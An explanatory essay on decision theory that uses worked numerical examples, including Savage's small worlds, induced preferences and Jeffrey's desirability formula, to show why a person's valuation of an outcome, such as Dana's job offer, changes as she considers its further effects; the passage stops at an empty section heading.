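# Why evaluations of outcomes change as more of their further effects are considered

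## Outcomes, utilities and three views of why a valuation changes

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their choices will bring. Its standard model consists of the acts open to a person, the possible outcomes of each act, and a number for each outcome, called its utility, which measures how good the outcome is by that person's own standards. An outcome, which many authors call a "consequence", is whatever the decision problem treats as the result of an act. But results have further effects. A new job leads to a move, which brings new neighbours and a longer journey to old friends, and there is no obvious place to stop tracing these effects. Someone who thinks longer about an outcome considers more of them, and she may well value the outcome differently as a result. Why her valuation changes is disputed. She may have reported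 an old value more accurately, improved a prediction, or formed a new value.

### Outcomes and expected utility

Suppose a raffle ticket carries a 30 per cent chance of a bicycle and a 70 per cent chance of nothing, and a friend offers the holder £50 for it. The holder gives the bicycle a utility of 100, nothing a utility of 0, and the £50 a utility of 40. The expected utility of keeping the ticket is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

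0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30.

That is less than 40, so by her own lights she should sell.

Utilities represent a person's preferences among lotteries. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if these preferences meet a few consistency conditions, we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A utility of 40 for £50 on this scale means that she would be indifferent between £50 for certain and a 40 per cent chance of the bicycle.

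Von Neumann and Morgenstern took outcomes as given. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, a teaching page, defines a lottery as a probability distribution over a known, finite set of outcomes, which may be sums of money, goods or events. The theory therefore assumes that the list of outcomes is complete and that the person already knows how she ranks lotteries over them. None of its conditions on those rankings concerns an outcome's further effects, such as what owning a bicycle might lead to. Game theorists do much the same. According to *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, the usual models of games played over time assign utilities only to terminal histories, the points where play stops, and assume that the players' preferences follow from those utilities alone.

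This does no harm for a raffle, but in larger decisions it matters a good deal what an outcome includes. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires an outcome to settle everything the agent cares about. In one of its examples, Emily is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less at random, and then turns down £1 to swap it for the blue. No utilities fit both choices if an outcome is just a mug, but it is easy to find some that do if the outcome also includes giving up something she already owns.

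By that standard, "takes the job in another city" is not an outcome, because it leaves open nearly everything a person would want to know. But people do evaluate things like this. Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to cases where the person must supply her own probabilities, conceded that what a practical decision problem treats as an outcome is really an act with uncertain consequences.

### What is valued for itself and what is valued for its effects

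Something has terminal value for a person to the extent that she values it for itself, and instrumental value to the extent that she values it for what it leads to. Schwarz similarly distinguishes between basic and derived desires. If she wants a hammer in order to hang a picture, that desire is derived, and it would vanish if she learned that the wall was solid concrete. Wanting a headache to stop is normally a basic desire.

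People differ in which outcomes they value for their own sake and which they value for their further effects. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, describe two people who want to increase their knowledge, one only because it will raise her salary and the other because she enjoys knowing things. Many outcomes have both kinds of value. A job, for example, can be pleasant and also help someone get a better one.

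Schwarz's example of a person looking for a flat adds a complication. She finds a floor area of 200 square metres very attractive taken alone, but she might be sorry to learn that she will be living in a flat that size, because it suggests a high rent or a distant suburb. The size is evidence of the bad location but does not cause it. The overall value of a prospect therefore depends on what else is likely to be true if it comes about, whether or not the prospect is the cause.

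### Dana's job offer

A firm in another city offers Dana a job. A friend immediately asks her how good it would be to accept, on a scale where 0 is the worst way the next stage of her life could go and 100 is the best. She says 70. She spends the evening thinking about what would follow: the rent, the distance from her father, her new colleagues, and the jobs this one tends to lead to. At the end of the evening she says 58.

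The 70 is her first evaluation and the 58 is her considered evaluation. The revision is the considered evaluation minus the first, here −12. She received no news about the firm or the city during the evening, so the revision came only from thinking.

If the two numbers are utilities, the difference between them affects her choices. When she values the job at 70, she would give it up only for a gamble with at least a 70 per cent chance of the best future on her scale and otherwise the worst. When she values it at 58, a 58 per cent chance would be enough. Before supper she also preferred the job to any option she values between 58 and 70, such as staying where she is, but afterwards she prefers that option to the job.

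The argument that such revisions are to be expected has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What people call an outcome has further effects.
2. The agent cares about some of them.
3. At any moment she has considered only some of those she cares about.
4. So considering more of them can change the value she assigns to the outcome.

The first premise is hard to deny if an outcome is anything less than a full description of the future. A theorist who keeps to the strict standard can deny it, but nobody has ever listed the outcomes that standard requires for a real decision.

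Premise 2 is a claim about what people are like. If David Hume was right that no ultimate aim is contrary to reason, a person could rationally care about the moment of accepting the job and nothing afterwards. Dana does care about what happens afterwards, and a person who didn't would be unusual.

The third premise has experimental support. Bond and colleagues asked business students who were choosing a summer internship to spend a week thinking about what they wanted from it. The researchers reminded them halfway through and encouraged them to consult other people. After sending in their lists, the students saw a master list of 29 objectives and ticked those that mattered to them. The 28 students who finished the study ticked 14.8 on average, of which only 6.8 matched objectives they had listed themselves. They rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as the ones they had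 listed, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a nine-point scale.

A checklist can persuade people that they care about things they had never cared about. As a partial safeguard, the researchers added a decoy objective at the rating stage. The students gave it only 2.9, so they were not approving everything they were shown. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the gaps either. In an earlier study in the same paper, on choosing a business school, students who wrote short lists did not later recognise more missing objectives than the others did.

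Objectives and further effects overlap heavily here, though they are not quite the same. The master list included, for example, the chance of a full-time offer from the firm and help in deciding which courses to take the next year. A more important limitation is that the researchers did not ask whether the students valued any particular internship differently after seeing the list. Their results support the third premise, but the conclusion still needs an argument.

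The conclusion is only that a valuation can change when someone considers more of an outcome's effects. The newly considered effects might cancel out, or Dana might already have made a fair allowance for them without going through them one by one. The conclusion also doesn't specify the direction of any change, since someone else might have raised their valuation of the same offer from 58 to 70 after an evening of thought.

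Changes of taste, mood or character are a separate matter. If Dana had become tired and gloomy by ten o'clock, or had stopped liking big cities during the evening, her number might have dropped without her considering any further effects. Some choices also change the chooser. Schwarz describes someone who, while sober, would rather have one drink than none or two, but who often wants a second once she has had the first. Such cases raise the question of whether the chooser's present or later wishes should count. The argument above does not depend on the answer, because Dana's tastes, temperament and mood are the same when she gives 58 as when she gave 70.

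### Three explanations of the move from 70 to 58

On the **report-error view**, accepting the job has one fixed utility for Dana, and any number she gives is that utility plus random error. The true figure might be 64, in which case her first answer was six too high and her second six too low. Or it might be 58, and the evening gave her time to report it accurately. Someone who holds this view can grant all three premises and still deny that they explain the revision, because the job's utility already included its effects on her rent and her father when her friend first asked, and only her report of it changed.

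On the **forecast view**, Dana has fixed utilities only for complete histories, which are descriptions of how everything she cares about turns out. The value of any ordinary outcome, such as accepting a job, is the expected utility of the histories it may lead to, so it depends on how likely she thinks each history is.

Schwarz sets the matter up this way, and the textbook gives the example of an agent who cares about only two things, being free of pain and being admired. She gives a utility of 1 to being in pain and admired, and −5 to being in pain and not admired. The value she gives to being in pain therefore depends on how likely she thinks it is that she would be admired in that case. If she is 90 per cent sure, the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If she is only 20 per cent sure, it is −3.8. The utilities of 1 and −5 are the same in both cases. The same textbook describes someone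 who wants to be invited to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer, without any change in her basic desires.

On the forecast view, the evening led Dana to give more probability to histories she likes less. How this takes her valuation from 70 to 58 depends on which sequels she distinguishes and how probable she thinks each one is. Unlike the party-goer, Dana had no news, so a defender of this view must also accept that thinking alone can change a person's probabilities.

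On the **open-ended view**, a person evaluates events that are each only partly described, and further thought makes these evaluations more coherent with one another. There need not be a fixed utility function underlying them. Abram Demski presents this idea in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), drawing on a version of decision theory due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The usual procedure assigns a utility to each complete world and calculates an event's value by averaging over the worlds in which it happens. In Demski's version, the evaluations attach directly to events. The value of an event must still equal the probability-weighted average of the values of the more specific events that make it up, but neither the event's value nor those more specific values are defined from the other. There may also be no most specific events, because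 it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail.

Dana's 70 was then her evaluation of "I take the job", an event that leaves most details unspecified. During the evening she evaluated some more specific events, such as taking the job and seeing her father twice a year, and found that these evaluations were consistent with 58 for taking the job, not 70. Each of the more specific events also leaves details open, so she could divide it further.

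Shafer took a similar view earlier, in *Savage Revisited* (1986). He held that people construct both their preferences and the simplified frameworks in which they judge those preferences. In his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be convincing.

If the revisions are not aimed at a fixed function, it is less clear what should govern them. Demski favours letting a person revise her expectations however she likes, as long as nobody can too easily find a set of bets that would guarantee her a loss. According to a critical review published with the post, the post does not explain how observations should change the values of events, as a complete theory would have to.

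Defenders of the forecast and open-ended views both accept the argument from further effects. Both can say that Dana had considered little of what would follow when she first gave a number, and that she changed it because she then considered more. They disagree about whether her numbers are estimates of a fixed utility. If the forecast view is right, she already had preferences over complete histories before the offer arrived, and these preferences, together with the right probabilities, determine what accepting the job is worth to her. The 58 is an estimate of that value and may be a poor one. If the open-ended view is right, there may be no such value, and the most that can be said for 58 over 70 is that it agrees better with the other evaluations she has made so far.

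## Savage's small worlds: an outcome is an act with uncertain consequences

Savage addressed the problem of further effects in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. His theory requires outcomes that settle everything the person cares about, and he doubted that real decisions have such outcomes. In a section called "Small worlds", he tried to explain why people could still use the theory for ordinary choices. He succeeded for utilities, but for probabilities he needed a condition that he did not know how to check.

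### From an omelette to a whole life

In Savage's model, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, an outcome is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns one outcome to each state. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelette in the state where the egg is good, but gets no omelette and wastes five good eggs in the state where it is rotten. He could also break it into a saucer first, which protects the other five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash, or throw it away unopened.

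Savage considered two complaints about this model. One was that the cook may not know what an act leads to even when he knows the state, because he may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage replied that the model then needs four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. The other complaint was that decisions lead to further decisions, because a cook who ruins the omelette has to find another breakfast. Savage replied that the list of acts should be extended to include whole plans, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast".

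Both replies work, but they make the problem larger. Someone who keeps giving them ends up facing a single decision about how to live from now on, with an instruction for every contingency. Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to expect anyone to make that decision, because it is so far beyond human powers. He thought even planning a picnic or playing chess this way was too much. He thought people instead confine their attention to a world small enough to "look before they leap" within it. He had no rule for choosing such a world and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience. Economists have kept looking for one. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) study when a limited picture of the world is adequate for a given decision.

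A small world omits distinctions without ruling out any possibilities. If each of a dozen eggs may be good or rotten, the dozen has 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares about only the one brown egg needs to distinguish only two states. "The brown egg is rotten" completely describes her small world, and it covers 2,048 states of the larger one.

### Jones and the convertible

Jones can buy either a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. Analysts usually treat these as three sure things and ask which one he likes best. Savage pointed out that this ignores a lot of uncertainty. The convertible is fragile, and Jones will think that worth putting up with only if he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm and scenic. If he or someone in his family falls ill and money runs short, he will wish he had bought no car. If prices are about to rise steeply, almost any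 durable goods will be better than cash.

Savage concluded that a consequence, his word for an outcome, is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". In practical problems, people have to treat acts with uncertain consequences as if they were sure consequences. He applied this even to winning nothing in a lottery, because how good it is to go home with nothing depends on how everything else turns out.

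Savage held much the same opinion later. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes a letter in which Savage admitted to the economist Robert Aumann that the outcomes he had been describing were not ultimate. He wrote that an ultimate analysis "might seem desirable, but probably it does not exist". This is awkward for the forecast view, which needs fixed utilities for complete histories. Savage's formal theory is close to that view, yet he suspected that the ultimate descriptions it requires did not exist.

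Some later writers see this difficulty as a limit of Savage's theory. The thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* calls it "option uncertainty" when a person cannot assign a single outcome to each state, and counts such cases among those that Savage's theory for small worlds does not cover. Savage himself would have added more states, as he did for the omelette. But adding states only helps if the person can stop at some point and still trust the answer, and Savage turned to that question next.

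### Cutting a small world out of the grand one

Savage pretended, "tongue in cheek", that the grand world exists, and then examined what a person loses by looking at only part of it. In the grand world, each state resolves all uncertainty, so each act gives the person a definite utility in each state. She has a probability for every event and prefers acts with higher expected utility.

Savage builds a small world by sorting the grand-world states into groups and treating each group as one small-world state. "Jones gets his holiday" could be such a state, although it leaves open the weather, his health and the price of petrol. Savage then treats a few grand-world acts as the small world's outcomes. For Jones, these might be driving away the convertible, driving away the sedan, pocketing a thousand dollars and going home with nothing. How good each act is still depends on the grand-world state,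 but in the small world each counts as a single outcome.

An act in the small world assigns one of these prizes to each small-world state, much as a lottery ticket does. Each small-world state is a group of grand-world states. The group that a grand-world state belongs to determines which prize the ticket gives Jones, and the particular state determines what that prize is worth. Every ticket therefore amounts to a grand-world act, and Jones ranks tickets as he ranks those acts.

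Savage wanted the small world to be a microcosm, a faithful miniature of the grand world. First, Jones's preferences among tickets must satisfy the theory's seven postulates, which are conditions of consistency. Second, the probabilities revealed by these preferences must match his probabilities in the grand world, and third, the utility of each prize must equal its expected utility there. Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it meets the first requirement, whether or not it meets the other two. The postulates guarantee only that some probabilities and utilities fit Jones's choices, and these may differ from the ones he actually has.

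### Utilities carry over but probabilities may not

Utilities turn out to be safe. Savage proved, and found it "somewhat surprising", that in every pseudo-microcosm the expected utility of a prize in the grand world will serve as its utility in the small one. Probabilities are less reliable. Take an event B in the small world and two prizes, h and g, with h the better on average. If P(B) is the person's real probability for B, the probability that fits her choices among tickets is

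Q(B) = E(h − g | B) × P(B) / E(h − g).

E(h − g) is the average amount by which h is better than g, and E(h − g | B) is the average amount if B happens. Whenever B makes the difference between the prizes larger than usual, Q(B) is higher than P(B).

Suppose that B is the event that Jones gets his holiday, and that he gives it a probability of 0.5. The convertible is worth 30 more to him than nothing if he goes away and 10 more if he stays at home, so its average advantage is 20. Then

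Q(B) = 30 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.75.

He believes the holiday is as likely as not, but he chooses among tickets as if it had a 75 per cent chance. A ticket that wins him the convertible only if he gets the holiday is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to him. Another ticket wins him the convertible if someone draws a red ball from a drum. The draw has no bearing on his holiday, so a convertible won that way is worth the average of 20, and the ticket is worth 15 only if the chance of red is 75 per cent. An observer who measures beliefs by matching bets against drums will therefore record his probability for the holiday as 0.75.

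Now suppose the sedan is added and is worth 24 more than nothing with the holiday and 8 more without it, or 16 more on average. The table shows the value of four tickets, calculated first from the grand world and then from the average values of the prizes.

| Ticket | Value in the grand world | Small world, holiday at 0.75 | Small world, holiday at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible if holiday, nothing if not | 15 | 15 | 10 |
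| Nothing if holiday, convertible if not | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Convertible if holiday, sedan if not | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| Sedan if holiday, convertible if not | 17 | 17 | 18 |

The false probability gives the right value every time. Jones's real probability, combined with the average values of the prizes, gives the wrong value for all four tickets and makes him look indifferent where he has a clear preference.

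Like the convertible, the sedan has an advantage over nothing that is three times as large with the holiday as without it. Jones's choices are therefore all consistent with one another, and an observer cannot detect the error from them. If the sedan were instead worth 9 in both cases, Jones would not mind whether he won it on the holiday or on its failure, though he would still much rather win a convertible on the holiday. The observer would infer equal probabilities from his bets when the prize was a sedan and unequal ones when it was a convertible. That pattern violates one of Savage's postulates, so the observer could tell that something was wrong.

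To rule the error out, Savage needed the following condition for every pair of prizes f and g and every small-world event B with a positive probability:

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g).

In words, learning that B has happened must not change how much better one prize is than another on average. The holiday does not meet this condition. A lottery drum normally does, because the numbers drawn make no difference to what a car is worth to Jones unless he or someone he deals with holds other tickets.

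Savage was dissatisfied with this condition because he saw no way to verify it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Jones would have to work out what each prize was worth across the many grand-world states inside each small-world event, which is the work a small world is supposed to save him. Once a small world satisfies the postulates, the condition need only hold for one pair of prizes that differ in average value, and it would hold for two prizes that were each worth the same in every grand-world state. But such prizes would be ultimate outcomes, and Savage had already said that there may be nothing close to one. He thought it unlikely that a pseudo-microcosm would fool anybody in practice, but admitted that his failure to find a usable test was "ground for caution". *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) treats the problem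 as more serious. It starts from the claim that Savage's axioms justify maximising expected utility when a person models all her uncertainties explicitly, but do not by themselves justify it in a small world.

The result about utilities only partly explains why Dana moved from 70 to 58 in an evening. It defines the value of an ordinary outcome as its average over whatever may follow. But Savage's proof starts from a person who has a utility for each grand-world state and has already done the averaging, so it does not describe someone who is still partway through. As Gaifman and Liu (2018) note in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Savage's ideal person has unlimited powers of deduction, and such a person would never revise a number just by working out what followed from her own beliefs and preferences.

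The result about probabilities also implies that thinking about further effects can change a person's choices without changing her evaluation of the outcome, and that this can look like a change of belief. Suppose that on Monday Jones values the convertible at 20 and has not connected it with his holiday. On Tuesday he sees the connection. He still values the convertible at 20 on average, but the value he puts on a ticket that wins him the convertible if the holiday happens rises from 10 to 15. The observer with the drum records that Jones's confidence in his holiday has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, although Jones has only noticed that the convertible is more useful to him if the holiday happens.

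### A prize is an opportunity to choose

In the same section, Savage also conceded that a lottery prize is really an opportunity to choose among acts, since a person who wins cash can then buy any of many things. He thought this description was more accurate than his own but more complicated. As a first attempt, he let the best available act represent the whole set, so a thousand dollars counts as whatever Jones would do with it.

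The shortcut works if the person can wait for the news before she chooses, but often she can't. Suppose Ruth holds a ticket that will pay £2,000 or nothing, and today is the last day to book a trip she wants. She values having both the money and the trip at 100, the money alone at 40, and neither at 0. If she books and the money does not come, she will be in debt, an outcome she values at −40.

If Ruth hears the result today, she books only if she has won. She has an even chance of winning, so her ticket is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If the result comes next month, she must decide whether to book before she knows it. Booking gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−40) = 30 and not booking gives 0.5 × 40 = 20, so she books, and the ticket is worth 30. The sum of money, the odds and her tastes are the same in both cases.

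£2,000 also has no single utility for her while she waits. If she is certain to get it, it is worth 100. If she has a 20 per cent chance and will hear next month, she does not book, and the ticket is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, which fits a utility of 40 for the money. At an even chance she books, and the ticket is worth 30, which fits a utility of 60. With a probability p of winning, the ticket is worth the larger of 40p (not booking) and 140p − 40 (booking), and she switches plans at p = 0.4. If £2,000 had a single utility, the ticket's value would rise in one straight line as p rose from 0 to 1.

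Ruth follows expected utility throughout. The problem arises from leaving out the booking and treating the money as the outcome. Economists call preferences like hers, among sums of money, induced preferences, because they derive from preferences about what the money will be used for. Even if a person's preferences over what she consumes satisfy the expected-utility axioms, her preferences over income may depend on when she learns what it will be, and they will not in general have an expected-utility form. This general result goes back to work that includes *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (Spence and Zeckhauser, 1972) and *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (Machina, 1984).

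Kreps and Porteus (1979) took up the same difficulty in *Temporal von neumann-morgenstern and induced preferences*, and Kraus and Sagi (1999) later suggested in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice* that a theory of changing tastes could resolve it. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) begins with the practical form of the problem, which is that people usually have to wait for a lottery's result. If they must decide what to consume in the meantime, the lottery's utility will differ from its expected utility.

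People can also want early news that they can't use. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) point out that early news about income improves decisions about what to consume now, whereas early news about consumption itself comes too late to change anything. Someone who still wants to hear it early values knowing for its own sake. *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) makes the same distinction, and notes that the model Kreps and Porteus published in 1978 is designed to include this taste for knowing. Ruth wants early news only because she can use it, so for her, hearing in time to book is one of the ticket's further effects.

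Induced preferences explain only some apparent violations of expected utility. *Behavior under risk* (Epstein, 1992) cites Machina's argument that delay can justify a utility function that is not linear in probabilities. But most of the laboratory evidence against expected utility that it surveys comes from one-shot choices, where people have no plans to make while waiting.

Savage could answer Ruth's case as he answered the question about breakfast, by treating "take the ticket and book" and "take the ticket and don't book" as different acts, each with an ordinary expected utility. This is correct, but an observer who sees only the tickets cannot apply it. *Induced Preferences, Nonadditive Beliefs, and Multiple Priors* (Kelsey and Milne, 1999) studies a person who obeys all of Savage's axioms and can also take hidden actions that affect how likely the outcomes are. When A and B cannot both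 happen, her probability for "A or B" may still seem to an outsider to differ from the sum of her probabilities for A and for B.

Dana's job is a prize of this kind too. Much of what it offers is later choices about where to live, whom to befriend and when to move on. Accepting is worth more to her if she can keep her old flat until the trial period ends than if she has to sell it first, even though the job is the same. A question about "taking the job" has no definite answer until it specifies when she must commit herself.

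### Whether the theory needs a grand world

Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's framework but ask how much of it he needed. To derive utilities, he assumed that for every outcome there is an act that produces it in every state. In the omelette problem, this requires an act that makes a good six-egg omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one. Similarly, a traveller would have to consider an act that gets them to their destination by plane even if the airline has cancelled the flight. Gaifman and Liu grant that people can imagine such impossible acts, but object that Savage's theory also requires people to rank them alongside possible ones.

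They prove that two acts with constant outcomes are enough, provided that one is better than the other and the theory covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes. The worse one gets a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1. Suppose the flight runs with probability 0.8, and the traveller considers an act that brings her in by plane if it runs and leaves her with the worse constant outcome if it doesn't. If she finds this just as good as a 0.6 chance of the better constant outcome, then arriving by plane has a utility of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and she never has to consider arriving on a cancelled flight. They also show that Savage didn't need an assumption he disliked, that the family of events is closed under infinite combinations.

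This simplifies the theory and makes its demands on a person's imagination more realistic, but it does not solve the problem of the convertible. Each of the two remaining constant outcomes must still be equally good whatever else happens, and they are the same two fixed points that Savage wanted for his own test. If the better one is like the convertible, worth more in some events than in others, the method will again produce Q where it should produce P.

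Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, would restrict the theory instead. His *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap, and holds that Savage's theory is valid only there. Savage's son, in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), also takes the remark about the picnic to mean that his father's approach applied only to small worlds. On Binmore's reading, to look before she leaps a person has to start with her gut feelings, ask what she would believe after each possible course of events, and adjust her conflicting answers until they agree. Savage did something similar when he changed his answers about a set of gambles after the French economist Maurice Allais got him to answer inconsistently.

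Binmore is writing about probabilities, but his point also applies to values. If Dana had already examined everything that might follow from the job, an evening's thought would not have changed her number. The change suggests that she was not in a small world when her friend asked, and she may still not have been in one after thinking it over.

Few decisions pass such a strict test. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, yet Savage gave chess as an example of something that nobody can plan completely. The rules of chess determine every possible game, but no player can examine them all. Nobody can even list the possible consequences of buying a convertible. Taken literally, the test would exclude Jones's purchase of one, which Savage had introduced as a simple example of the decisions he hoped to cover.

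Modica proposes adding the person's doubts to the model. In Savage's system, an outcome has the same value as an act that yields it in every state. Modica separates the two values, because a person who suspects that she has left something out will not regard an act that seems sure to bring an outcome as equivalent to the outcome itself. He assumes that she values a good outcome more than the act that seems sure to bring it, and a bad outcome less than the corresponding act, with a neutral point between good and bad. A smaller gap between the two values means that she trusts her own picture of the problem more. If Dana's neutral point is 50 and the life she imagines in the new city is worth 70, then taking the job might be worth only 66 to her, although she cannot name anything that would go wrong. It is convenient to assume that doubt always moves values towards the neutral point, but a person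 could reasonably suspect that the things she has overlooked are mostly bad.

Shafer held that people construct their small worlds. If so, they do not need to check them against a grand one. He also rejected the common defence of Savage's postulates that experiments showing people violate them have no bearing on whether people ought to follow them. He argued that Savage's case for the postulates relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. He added that another kind of argument is sometimes more convincing than the comparison with a game of chance.

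On this view, Savage's condition is still useful for judging the comparison. In a game of chance, the draw does not change what the prize is worth. In Jones's bet on his holiday, the result does change it, and he can discover this by noticing a single connection between the car and the holiday, without describing a grand world. But he cannot establish in the same way that there are no other connections.

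## How dividing an outcome into its possible sequels changes its value

Richard Jeffrey's theory comes closer than Savage's to describing an evening like Dana's. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey dropped the division between acts, states and outcomes, along with the requirement that an outcome settle everything the person cares about. In his theory, an outcome has a value however roughly a person describes it, and one formula connects the value of a rough description with the values of finer ones. Applying the formula lowers Dana's valuation from 70 to 58. But the formula also implies that she should never have said 70, which makes it hard to use to explain why she changed her mind.

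### Acts, states and outcomes as propositions

Savage's cook faces a state (the sixth egg is rotten), an act (he breaks it into the bowl) and an outcome (he gets no omelette). For Jeffrey, all three are propositions, things that can be true or false. A person gives each proposition a probability and a value, which Jeffrey called its desirability. One way to gauge desirability is to ask how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. The proposition that Schwarz's flat-hunter will live in 200 square metres may have a low desirability for her, even though she likes the size.

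Desirabilities must obey an averaging axiom. If A and B cannot both be true, and at least one of them has a positive probability, then

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose that at most one letter will arrive tomorrow, either from an old friend or from the tax office. The friend's letter has a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 80, and the tax office's letter has a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 20. The news that a letter is coming has a desirability of (0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) / 0.4 = 35. This is closer to 20 than to 80 because the tax office is the more likely sender.

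The axiom also shows how to divide a single proposition. Take any proposition A and any other proposition S. Whenever A is true, either "A and S" is true or "A and not S" is true, and never both. Putting these two in place of A and B in the axiom gives

Des(A) = [P(A and S) × Des(A and S) + P(A and not S) × Des(A and not S)] / P(A).

P(A and S) divided by P(A) is P(S | A), the probability of S given A. So

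Des(A) = P(S | A) × Des(A and S) + P(not S | A) × Des(A and not S).

The same steps work for a longer list of possibilities, as long as exactly one of them must be true if A is. The general formula is

Des(A) = Σ P(S | A) × Des(A and S),

where the sum runs over every S on the list. The probability of A itself has cancelled out. That is convenient when A is an act, because someone who is still deciding whether to do something may have no idea how likely she is to do it.

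This formula resembles the ordinary one for expected utility, except that the values on the right are of the same kind as the value on the left. "A and S" is itself a proposition that leaves details open, so a person can apply the formula to it again. Jeffrey's calculation need not end, unlike Savage's, which ends at outcomes that leave no details open. Bolker's axioms for Jeffrey's theory assume that a person can always divide a proposition further.

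Because the probabilities are conditional on A, the formula counts an act as good if the act is a sign of something good, even when it does nothing to cause it. Many philosophers therefore reject the formula as a guide to choice. The dispute hardly affects Dana's case, since her move would cause nearly everything she considers that evening.

### Dana's evening in numbers

When her friend asks, Dana values taking the job at 70. The rent, her father and the new colleagues all bear on whether she would last there, so she starts with that question. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would stay and a 40 per cent chance that she would leave within a year. She values taking the job and staying at 80. Taking it and leaving would mean two moves with little to show for them, and she values that at 40. The formula gives

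0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64.

Later she thinks about her partner, who would have to look for work in the new city. If the two of them stay, she gives her partner an even chance of finding any. She values staying at 90 if her partner finds work and at 50 if not, so staying is worth

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70,

and no longer 80. With the new figure, taking the job is worth

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58.

| What Dana has divided | Taking the job and staying | Taking the job and leaving | Taking the job |
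|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | not considered | not considered | 70 |
| Staying or leaving | 80 | 40 | 64 |
| Staying, by whether her partner finds work | 70 | 40 | 58 |

When Dana thought about her partner, the value of staying fell by 10 points, but the value of the job fell by only 6, because the chance of staying is 0.6. When the value of one sequel changes, the value of the outcome always changes by that amount times the sequel's probability. If Dana had discovered that leaving would be 10 points worse, the value of the job would have fallen by 4 points.

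Some divisions leave an outcome's value unchanged. Suppose Dana now divides leaving in the same way. She thinks that if they left within a year, there is a 25 per cent chance that her partner would have found work by then and would have to give it up, an outcome she values at 10. Otherwise they would both be glad to go, which she values at 50. The average is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40, the same as her first figure. It is the same because she had already made a fair allowance for her partner when she first evaluated leaving, which she had not done when she first evaluated staying.

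### Why a coherent Dana would have said 58 at once

Dana could have started with her partner. On her figures, her partner finds work with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. In that case the chance that they stay is 0.75, and the job is worth 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70. If her partner finds nothing, the job is worth 50 whether they stay or leave. The total is

0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58.

This agreement is expected, because each use of the formula only rewrites Des(A) in terms of other numbers. If all of a person's numbers obey the averaging axiom, every way of dividing the outcome must give the same total, which is also the value she gives the outcome before dividing it. If Dana's numbers had all obeyed the axiom, she would have told her friend 58 before supper, and her answer would not have changed during the evening.

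In Jeffrey's theory, dividing an outcome into its sequels never changes its value for a fully coherent person. If it changes the value for Dana, she may already have held the finer opinions without putting them together, in which case her numbers were incoherent when she said 70. Or she may have had no opinion about, say, staying while her partner looked for work and found none until she considered it, in which case her earlier numbers were incomplete. Real people are probably in both positions at once, and it is hard for an observer to tell which is which.

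The fault may not be visible in Dana's preferences either. She values the job at 70, which lies between her 80 for staying and her 40 for leaving, as an average should. An observer who knew only how she ranked the three propositions would see nothing wrong. To detect the error, the observer would also need to know that she gives staying a probability of 0.6, which makes the average 64. If she had valued the job at 85, above both of the ways it could go, she would have been incoherent whatever the probabilities were.

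Coherence alone doesn't determine which number she should give up. She values staying at 80 and leaving at 40, so she could have kept her 70 by raising the probability of staying to 0.75, since 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70. She moves to 58 only because she trusts her finer judgements more than her overall impression. There is some reason to do so, because a year in a new city with an unemployed partner is easier to picture than "taking the job", and someone who tries to picture "taking the job" may just imagine the version that goes well.

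But a person's overall impression can also reflect things they fail to list. Someone who has moved for work three times may have a sound sense of how such moves turn out and still do a poor job of dividing the next one into its possible sequels. The 90, the 50 and the 40 are also first evaluations. Dana gave the 90 as quickly as she had given the 70, and the outcome she was rating still leaves open whether her partner would like the new work.

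The third premise of the argument from further effects was that at any moment a person has considered only some of the effects she cares about. An ideal agent in Jeffrey's theory has always considered all of them, so the argument applies only to reasoners with limited time and abilities. It needs an account of what such people may reasonably think before they have worked everything out, and of how their opinions should change as they do.

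### Changing one's mind without new evidence

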